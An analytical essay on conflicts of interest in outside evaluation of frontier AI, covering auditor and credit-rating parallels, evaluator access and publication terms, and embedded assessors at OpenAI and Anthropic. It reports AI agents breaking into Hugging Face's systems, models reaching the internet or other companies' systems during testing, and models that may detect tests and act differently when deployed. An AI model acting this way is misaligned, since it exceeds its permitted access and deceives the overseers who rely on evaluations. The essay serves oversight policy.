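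Moore and colleagues themselves describe the evidence that clients' hiring and firing of auditors harms audit quality as indirect. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* gave a hypothetical case to 80 experienced auditors from international firms and found them unintentionally reluctant to warn investors about a client in trouble. The auditors feared that a warning would push the client into bankruptcy, which is a different worry from losing its fees.

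### When softening a finding pays

The financial part of the pressure can be put into a short formula. An evaluator that cares only about money will soften a harsh finding if

pR > qL

Here p is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, and R is the future fees from that client minus the cost of the work. A softened report may give a false pass to a system that should have failed. The chance that someone exposes the false pass is q, and the evaluator would then lose L.

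With invented figures of p = 0.4, R = $10 million, q = 0.05 and L = $30 million, a harsh report costs the evaluator $4 million on average and a softened one costs $1.5 million, so softening saves it $2.5 million. The table shows what happens when one figure changes at a time.

| Invented case | Harsh report costs (pR) | Softened report costs (qL) | Better for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $4m | $1.5m | Softening |
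| Exposure more likely: q = 0.15 | $4m | $4.5m | Honesty |
| Client more loyal: p = 0.1 | $1m | $1.5m | Honesty |
| Heavier loss: L = $90m | $4m | $4.5m | Honesty |
| Loss comes ten years later, discounted at 10% a year | $4m | $0.6m | Softening |

If nothing else changes, honesty is the better choice only when q rises above about 0.13, p falls below 0.15 or L exceeds $80 million. If the loss is ten years away, q would have to rise to about 0.35 rather than 0.13.

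Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases (17%) in which a company had misrepresented its accounts. That is higher than 0.13, but it covers only cases that came to light. If half of all misstatements stay hidden, the chance of a charge falls below 9%. On the other hand, some of the auditors were probably blameless, and an auditor's reputation can suffer without a charge, so 17% is only a loose guide to q.

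DeAngelo's model also gives a reason for optimism, because an auditor caught helping one client may lose the others. She called these other clients a "collateral bond" for good behaviour and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

AI evaluators have very few possible clients among frontier developers. Suppose an evaluator that was exposed would lose all its clients, each worth $10 million in future fees, but nothing else. With p and q as before, it would need more than eight clients for honesty to be more profitable. Only six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. An evaluator that worked for all six would have $60 million at stake, but qL would be only $3 million. It would have a stronger incentive to be honest if it also had many clients outside frontier AI.

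The formula leaves out integrity, which stops many people from doing this calculation at all. It also treats the evaluator as one person. In an accounting firm, a partner's career may depend on a single account, while the whole firm shares the damage from a scandal. Given the partner's own p and R, softening a report can therefore be in the partner's interest even when it is not in the firm's. The formula also doesn't fit someone who softens a report without realising it, because they won't weigh the risk of exposure.

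### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer can get a false pass by trying several evaluators, even if all of them are honest. Suppose a system deserves to fail, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If their errors are independent, a developer that tries five evaluators has about a 41% chance of at least one false pass (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten evaluators, the chance is about 65%.

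The developer benefits from commissioning several evaluations only if it can discard the unfavourable results. If it had to disclose every evaluation it had begun, readers would see one pass beside four failures. Few developers would pay for five full evaluations, but they may be able to find a lenient evaluator without doing so, by reading evaluators' past reports and asking several how they would approach the job. If one evaluator has a 30% chance of passing a bad system, a developer that identifies it can hire that one first.

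Trying several evaluators helps the developer less when they share errors. If all the evaluators use the same flawed test, they will all pass the system or all fail it, so trying five gives the same 10% chance of a false pass as trying one. Errors may also be only partly shared. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common flaw fools every evaluator, and independent mistakes bring each one's total error rate up to 10%. Five attempts then produce at least one false pass about 27.5% of the time.

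Shopping for a favourable evaluator works less well when evaluators make the same mistakes, but a second opinion also adds less information. If each of five evaluators has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly passing a system, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent and 1 in 10 when their errors are identical. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and they cite a concern that the two groups think alike about AI risk. A regulator that received five favourable reports from this pool should not treat them as five separate pieces of evidence.

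### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They once sold these ratings to investors, but in 1970 they began charging the companies that issued the bonds, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate investigations panel. Under this "issuer-pays" model, the company issuing a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

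During the housing boom of the 2000s, banks turned thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities, bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. Some slices were hard to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how bankers repackaged slices rated BBB or A into new securities. Rating agencies then gave the top slices of the new securities their highest rating, triple-A.

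Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 they had cut many triple-A ratings to junk. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Senate panel called the sudden mass downgrades the "immediate trigger" of the financial crisis. The FCIC put more weight on the collapse of the housing bubble, which it called the spark.

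*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that analysts at both agencies knew about the growing risks, which suggests that the ratings were not just an honest mistake about house prices. From outside, a shared mistake would have looked much like shared leniency. Accurate ratings would have slowed the flow of new securities and cut the agencies' profits. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* summarises the panel's timeline, in which the agencies knew in 2006 that high-risk mortgages were failing at a high rate but kept issuing investment-grade ratings for another six months.

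Still, issuers had paid for ratings for more than thirty years by then, so payment can't be the whole explanation. Regulators had also required financial institutions to use the agencies' ratings. Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, describes this in *Markets* (2010) as regulators handing over their own judgements about bonds. In 1975 the SEC created a category of officially recognised raters, which became a barrier to new firms. White (2009) told the Senate that only three recognised raters remained at the end of 2000.

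Recognition gave those three agencies what White (2007) called a captive audience. Regulated banks and insurers had to heed the ratings, and because these institutions bought so many bonds, the rest of the market generally had to heed the ratings too, even if most investors disagreed with them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that these legal requirements created pressure for inflated ratings. A bond needed a high rating to be eligible for purchase, but the rating didn't have to be accurate.

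White saw part of the danger before the crisis, warning in *The Credit Rating Industry* that regulation that artificially increased demand for ratings while restricting supply was "a recipe for shortages, rents, and distortions".

### What changes when the check is compulsory

Without a mandate, a developer can refuse an outside evaluation, but some will pay for a strict one anyway. Simunic and Stein describe earlier work in which managers hire a credible auditor because investors can't otherwise tell whether the managers are honest. A voluntary evaluation can help an AI company earn trust in the same way, but only if its audience trusts the evaluator, so the company has a reason to avoid evaluators known to be lenient.

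A mandate brings in companies that would have refused voluntary testing. Many of them want to satisfy the law rather than convince a sceptical customer, so the cheapest acceptable report is enough for them. Their behaviour matters most, because a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse a check. Even a lenient evaluator may catch an obvious failure at such a company, which is better than no check.

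The mandate can also strengthen the evaluator's incentive to soften a report. Suppose a developer used to commission evaluations only occasionally, so that R, the evaluator's expected future fees, was $3 million. With p at 0.4, a harsh report would have an expected cost of $1.2 million, less than the $1.5 million expected cost of softening, so the evaluator would do better to report honestly. A law that guarantees work every year could raise R to $10 million. At the same p, the expected cost of a harsh report would then be $4 million, and softening would be the better choice financially. The law may also reduce p somewhat, because the developer can no longer punish a critical evaluator by going without one, though it can still hire a rival.

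A legal benefit for passing, like the one California dropped from SB 813, would add to the pressure. Connecticut's pilot still offers a weaker benefit. Kalkar and colleagues note that verified companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

### What might keep a paid evaluator honest

The strongest argument for the developer-pays model is that evaluators have a reputation to protect. Benito Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, argues that an auditor's expected future earnings give it a private incentive to do good work, especially if its income comes from many clients. In the formula, a valuable reputation makes L larger.

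*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested whether auditors went easy on their most important clients, using data on 6,747 American companies audited by 499 local offices of the biggest accounting firms. Losing one client hardly affects a global firm, but it can force a local office to cut staff and its partners' pay. Auditors warned that 224 of the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow might not survive. Clients that were large relative to the office's business were more likely to receive a warning. Auditors also seemed to allow them less freedom to adjust their reported profits.

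This is good evidence against the simple view that auditors are most lenient with the clients who pay them most. But the study assumes that auditors are objective with their smaller clients, so it would not detect leniency toward all clients. Though it doesn't invalidate the figures, readers would want to know that Francis held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG and sent the paper to the SEC while the commission was considering limits on auditors' consulting work.

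The results also come from an industry in which the potential loss, L, can be enormous. Reynolds and Francis calculated that the damages in a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting firms. L is much smaller for a small AI nonprofit, which can lose only the assets it has.

Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the Enron scandal, but the prospect of such a large loss had not been enough to protect Enron's investors. Moore and colleagues note that Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards, and that senior leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Andersen had already failed in its audits of Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years.

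Competition on quality would help if the people choosing evaluators wanted accurate results. Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, considers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that manufacturers pay to test and certify the safety of electrical goods and other products. The system works because the people who buy a dangerous product are usually the ones it would hurt. But much of the harm from frontier AI could fall on people who aren't customers. For example, an AI model might attack the computers of a company that had no dealings with its developer. Customers therefore have less reason to insist on a strict evaluator. A larger choice of evaluators may then mainly make it easier for a developer to leave a strict one, which raises p.

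Liability can raise L directly, but it tends to come late. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* notes that the US government sued S&P in February 2013 over ratings from 2004 to 2007. Penalties can also be small. Keller Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* cites a $745,000 fine for accountants who had audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Legislators can also reduce liability. Moore and colleagues describe a 1995 American law, passed with generous support from the accounting industry, that significantly reduced auditors' liability in securities fraud cases. The immunity for IVOs in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would lower L in the same way.

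Bans on result-dependent fees address only direct rewards for a favorable result. Suppose a developer offers a $2 million bonus for a clean report. An evaluator that softens its findings would then gain $6 million, made up of the bonus and $4 million in future business it protects, against an expected loss of $1.5 million. A ban removes the bonus, but softening the findings would still protect the $4 million in future business, which is more than the expected loss.

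### Fathom's plan and its critics

Fathom wants governments to set safety outcomes and license competing IVOs to check whether AI companies achieve them. It argues that this would separate the company that builds a system from the body that tests it and the body that sets the standard. IVOs would examine the models with their own tools as well as reading the company's paperwork. Competition would push them to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any IVO whose work failed in practice. In its statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, Fathom calls for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom says it gets its funding from philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

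Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the market would reward speed and low cost rather than better tests. An IVO that did more than the government's minimum would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so successful IVOs would do only the minimum. He compares them to credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. A bank that met resistance from one agency could go to a more compliant one, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten the agency's survival. Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl argues it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

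That last point seems too strong. Developers would no longer reward good evaluators with more work, but whoever assigned the evaluators could, if they could tell which ones were accurate. If nobody can tell, competition won't improve accuracy under Fathom's plan either.

Weil, a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that to revoke the right private verifiers' licences, a government needs enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both, he argues, would have much less reason to hand verification to private bodies. He would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk.

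He is objecting to the weakest part of Fathom's plan. An IVO that lost its licence could lose all of its regulated work, so L would be large, but the threat would deter little if q is close to zero. However, checking evaluators takes fewer people than testing every model. A regulator that repeated one evaluation in five, and caught three out of four false passes in those, would raise q to 0.15. With the invented figures above, that would be just enough to make honesty more profitable. The regulator would still need people who could do the work, and it would have to publish what they found or punish the evaluators responsible.

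Fathom has moved closer to its critics' position. It now thinks verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. It also criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors instead of using evaluators the government licenses under conflict-of-interest rules. But a licence only limits which evaluators a developer can choose from, including under the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom supports.

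## Who controls access, time and publication

A developer can influence the result of an evaluation even if it doesn't pay for it. It decides which version of the model the evaluator tests, whether the evaluator can examine its internals, how long the work may last, which employees the evaluator may question and what the report may reveal. It also decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

An invitation to test a developer's next model can matter to an evaluator as much as a fee. In the formula pR > qL, R stood for the future income an evaluator would risk with a harsh report. For a nonprofit that takes no fees, R can stand for the value of seeing the next model before its release, because without early access it would have less to publish and might find it harder to attract donors and staff. Refusing the developer's money therefore lowers R but doesn't eliminate it.

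### The conditions in AEF-1

Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard to settle some of these questions before an evaluation begins. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, groups the standard's key conditions under five headings and explains how it meets each one.

| Condition | How SecureBio meets it | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Requests a near-final model and one without safeguards; discloses which it received; states publicly if its access was too limited | Whether to grant the request |
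| Few conflicts of interest | Accepts no fee that depends on results and no control by a developer; discloses funding and other conflicts | Whether to invite the evaluator back |
| Autonomy in analysis | Chooses its methods and controls the interpretation and text of its own report | Which systems are available for testing |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, tools, settings and results, how long it had access, and how any shortage affected its judgement | Facts about the model that only the developer knows |
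| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous biology and protected intellectual property; states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | What it identifies as confidential |

The AEF-1 standard binds the evaluators that adopt it. A developer can accept its conditions in a contract, but the standard can't force a developer to do so. An evaluator that gets too little access can only disclose this to its readers. Even that would be an improvement on most existing reports, which include very little information about the evaluator's access.

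Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard leaves large loopholes. Most of his objections concern jobs, families and donors, but one is that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he worries that he will lose a job offer and his next invitation if it is anything short of glowing. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every evaluator hopes for more work and readers would learn nothing about a particular report from a sentence admitting it.

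### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one test. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on Monday 26 October 2026, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings that Friday. On 6 November, SecureBio received updated release candidates. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

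SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, five fewer than the 20 business days that an evaluation under AEF-1 often needs. It had the release candidates for only the last six of those days. The final report reached OpenAI two weekdays before the release, which would have left little time to deal with a serious new problem.

On the other hand, OpenAI gave SecureBio unusually good access to different versions of the model. To prevent misuse in biology, a model like this is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers add system-wide protection. SecureBio tested versions with both protections, with the classifiers switched off, and with neither.

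One test measured whether the model would refuse to help someone evade biological screening. Every version with the full safeguards refused, but an early version with the classifiers off rarely did, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same conditions. An evaluator who had access only to the finished product would have recorded a perfect score and missed that the model's own refusals, one of the two layers of safeguards, had almost stopped working. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test.

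This is good evidence that an outside evaluator with the right access can improve a model before release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the whole problem, because a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It also gives developers summary statistics instead of results for each task, and forbids them to train on its tests.

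Evaluators therefore need some secrecy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for the problem of protecting both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send its questions there, so keeping the test private depends partly on the developer's promise not to look at them.

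### Who approves the report

METR published two reports in 2026 under quite different terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. They also let it read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR sent each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public version. According to METR, the redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

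In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI again provided good technical access, including the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

A lawyer can reasonably check a text for trade secrets, but a communications department's job is to protect the company's reputation. METR's note doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything, and a company that wanted to hide its influence would probably not have let METR publish the note. Still, a reader can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects the evidence or a negotiation. The earlier arrangement was much better in this respect, because the companies could withhold facts but not rewrite METR's judgement.

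One possible reason for the difference is that four companies took part in the first exercise, while in June METR was dealing only with OpenAI. Among the four, a company that demanded approval of the text would have stood out if the other three had not.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another AI safety nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

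The investigators had far too much material to read. They acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more days on site, the investigators could have checked more of it themselves, but Greenblatt said they also lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

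Mother Jones concluded that the investigation was not a complete study. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators' statements support that conclusion. California has since sued OpenAI too, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, outsiders spent six days on site investigating one of those incidents.

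According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn were all safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report. OpenAI attributes the dismissals to its rules on sensitive information, while two of the three blame their contacts with outside evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and an employee who talks to an evaluator in good faith may still break a legitimate rule. But whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking, because those who notice a problem can't be sure how much they are allowed to say and are safest saying nothing.

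### OpenAI's four assessors

After details of the Hugging Face incident came out, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

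| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI pre-approves staff for interviews; two public reports, with redactions for confidentiality |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope, which is narrower than it proposed |
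| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and safety documents | OpenAI pre-approves researchers for interviews; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

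These terms give evaluators much more than a few weeks with a finished model. Apollo, for instance, will see records of how OpenAI intervened during training and which behaviours its monitors flagged. METR will study a whole run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

The assessors will have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI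 before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. This helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it is much less useful to an employee who wants to raise a problem quietly, because OpenAI would learn of the contact before the employee could explain the problem.

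Suppose 100 people work on a model and five of them know that a safety monitor has been failing. An evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero. It may do so unintentionally, since managers naturally suggest the people who know the official account best. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as a benefit of outside assessment, but a company is poorly placed to choose the people who could point out its own blind spots.

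Apollo also agreed not to publish the answers it receives without first confirming them. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo must either establish this independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and it leaves a public record when the company refuses to confirm something. It also lets OpenAI keep the engineer's statement itself out of the report. Apollo's other terms are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

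Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. It can therefore be fully independent in how it studies this run and still have no way to find a problem in another. The selected run is the largest, which makes it a sensible place to look, and OpenAI would not obviously have chosen it to make itself look good.

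OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but not yet on its scope. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would get deeper access and information on how test results affect model release decisions. Both evaluators will therefore probably write their first reports while hoping for further work that OpenAI can withhold. They may well resist the pressure, but the arrangement is close to the one Bak-Coleman describes.

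All three dismissed researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and considers the four organisations credible. He objects that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he sees as the main thing an evaluator should check. OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its pledge under the White House Accord to have its safety controls independently assessed, although testing a training run does not amount to auditing the company's compliance.

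### The case for working inside the company

In black-box testing, an evaluator can only send questions to a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to go beyond black-box methods to uncover risks that a model's answers don't reveal. Deeper access may also show that a model is less dangerous than it looked.

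The need for access is greater if models can recognise a test. Apollo Research warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being evaluated could appear harmless to its evaluators and behave differently after release. Records of how the model behaved in training or in everyday use inside the company might solve this problem where more test questions of the same kind would not, since the model may not have taken those situations for tests.

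Much of this material is too sensitive to leave the developer's systems, and an outsider would struggle to understand it without help from the people who made it. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could learn. But it argues that detecting hidden goals takes different skills from building models, and that one outside team could develop those skills and use them at several companies.

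In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The developer should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them for particular findings.
2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
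3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and a narrow purpose.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

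OpenAI's programme meets part of the second condition, since it involves four organisations with different specialities, but falls well short of the fifth. Several people from Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted a six-week engagement with much less access than the signatories had demanded. It may reasonably have decided that partial access was better than none, but the gap between what they demanded and what Transluce accepted gives a rough idea of how far evaluators can insist on their own conditions when the developer is free to refuse.

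Many of the signatories lead organisations that could be hired for this kind of work, so they could benefit if the practice spreads. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed as university professors.

The main objection to embedding is the familiarity threat. An evaluator who relies on the company's staff for four months to help with its tools and explain its data may absorb their assumptions about which risks deserve attention. This influence is harder to notice than a friendship, and the evaluator can't report it on a disclosure form.

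Goodfire faces a related difficulty because its researchers will help OpenAI find and correct faults in models during training. This may make the models safer, but it resembles ordinary contract work. Goodfire would be badly placed to judge a training run it had helped to repair, so a separate organisation should do that.

Short engagements help keep evaluators from growing too close to the company, but an evaluator who leaves after six weeks has barely learned how the company works and needs its permission to return. A non-renewable term of a year or two would reduce both problems, because the evaluator would have time to understand the company and no next contract to protect. The developer could also let the evaluator's embedded staff collect the evidence while colleagues who had never worked there wrote the conclusions. Both arrangements would be expensive and would need more qualified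 people than the field probably has.

### What an evaluator can conclude

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit can support. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer.

At AAL-1, an evaluator can reach a conclusion about the systems it examined during the period when it examined them, but it still has to take some of the developer's statements on trust. At AAL-4, it should be able to say that the developer's claims are true and remain true, even if the developer were trying to mislead it. AAL-2 and AAL-3 fall in between, and the evaluator relies less on the developer's honesty as the level rises.

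According to RockCyber, a cybersecurity blog, the paper recommends that audits of frontier AI reach at least AAL-1 and that the leading developers soon aim for AAL-2. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A developer's willingness to give evaluators access would therefore not be enough for the highest levels, because nobody yet knows how to do the work. The levels also help show the limits of OpenAI's programme. Even Apollo's four-month assessment has an end date, covers selected models and relies partly on people whom OpenAI has approved. It could give good evidence about those models, but it could not support a lasting assurance about the company. A law that relies on an outside evaluation should state which kind of conclusion it needs. Otherwise, a developer can commission the easiest evaluation and call it an independent audit.

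### Reasons for limits and the replies to them

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards or publish it for others to use. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and internal records may contain customers' personal data. Even the AI Evaluator Forum, which demands employee-level access, accepts exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

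Outside testing can also cause harm directly. OpenAI has described incidents during evaluations by two outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given AI agents internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could really do. Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models for cybersecurity, meant to keep its tests offline, but a set-up mistake let the models reach the public internet. An evaluator that asks for a powerful model without safeguards has to show that it can contain it. Developers have also failed to contain their models. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model, tightens controls* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity testing.

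Most of these concerns justify controlling how evaluators see the material, but not withholding it. Evaluators can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, where they can examine the weights but not take them away. Apollo Research adds that privacy-preserving technology might let evaluators analyze a model's internals without being able to copy them, and points to cybersecurity as an industry that has solved similar problems. Neither method would give a developer a reason to bar evaluators from talking to a particular engineer.

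Fixed rules would also help, because a developer that negotiates each evaluation separately can present any restriction as a security measure. The EU has begun to write such rules for its own regulator, but private evaluators still have to negotiate their terms. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers the technical means companies must use to give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts.

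Some evidence will stay secret under any rules. Apollo Research suggests that an evaluator can review this evidence and publish only the conclusion. Readers could not check the reasoning, so they would depend entirely on the evaluator's competence and honesty. The evaluator's independence therefore matters more when a developer keeps more evidence confidential.

The evaluator should at least report what it could not see or publish. Staufer and colleagues drew on 28 earlier works to design an "audit card" for evaluations. It briefly describes who did the evaluation, its scope and methods, the evaluators' access, the integrity of the process and who reviewed the result. A developer could add the card to the system card it already publishes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail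 for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

When an evaluator reports that a developer withheld evidence, a regulator can do more with that information than an ordinary reader can. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors would catch a model acting covertly but refuses to show an evaluator the monitoring records. The evaluator should record the claim as unverified, and the regulator should not count it as a pass. The developer would then have a reason to show the records or find a secure way for the evaluator to read them.

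## Other business, investments and personal ties

An evaluator may have something to lose by criticising a developer even if the developer pays a fair fee, gives full access and doesn't interfere with the report. The evaluator may promote the developer's products or hope to sell it software. Its staff may own shares in the developer, have friends there or want to work there, and its donors may have invested in the developer. In the formula pR > qL, R must therefore include everything the evaluator hopes to get from the developer, not only fees for evaluations.

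Suppose an evaluator expects $10 million from future evaluations, as in the invented figures used earlier, and another $40 million from other business with the same developer. If a harsh report puts all of it at risk, the expected cost of honesty rises from $4 million to $20 million. The chance of exposure would then have to exceed 67% for honesty to pay better. But a large firm also has more to lose from a scandal. If exposure would cost it $300 million instead of $30 million, a chance of about 7% would be enough.

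### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Faculty will red-team Anthropic's models (try to make them misbehave), assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, but it is not clear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture.

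Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and it was already discussing a similar pilot with METR, in which METR would use its own funds. The agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

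The two companies had much bigger plans together outside evaluation. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an "Accenture Anthropic Business Group" to help companies adopt its Claude models. Accenture would train about 30,000 staff on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment. The companies would also sell a joint product to heads of corporate IT and invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new Claude services.

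Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, sales partner and evaluator. It announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in the same month, so evaluating OpenAI would raise much the same problem.

Anthropic disclosed the fee, and the December deal was public. But NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work acknowledged the potential conflict. Anthropic presented Accenture's experience with corporate customers as a qualification. It may well be one, since a firm that has installed Claude in many companies should know how it fails in practice. Readers would still want to know whether sales managers can see Faculty's findings, and whether anyone's bonus depends on both kinds of work.

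American rules forbid an accounting firm to have a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except as an ordinary customer. In 2004 a judge at the SEC barred Ernst & Young from taking new public-company audit clients for six months because it had developed and marketed software with PeopleSoft while auditing PeopleSoft's accounts.

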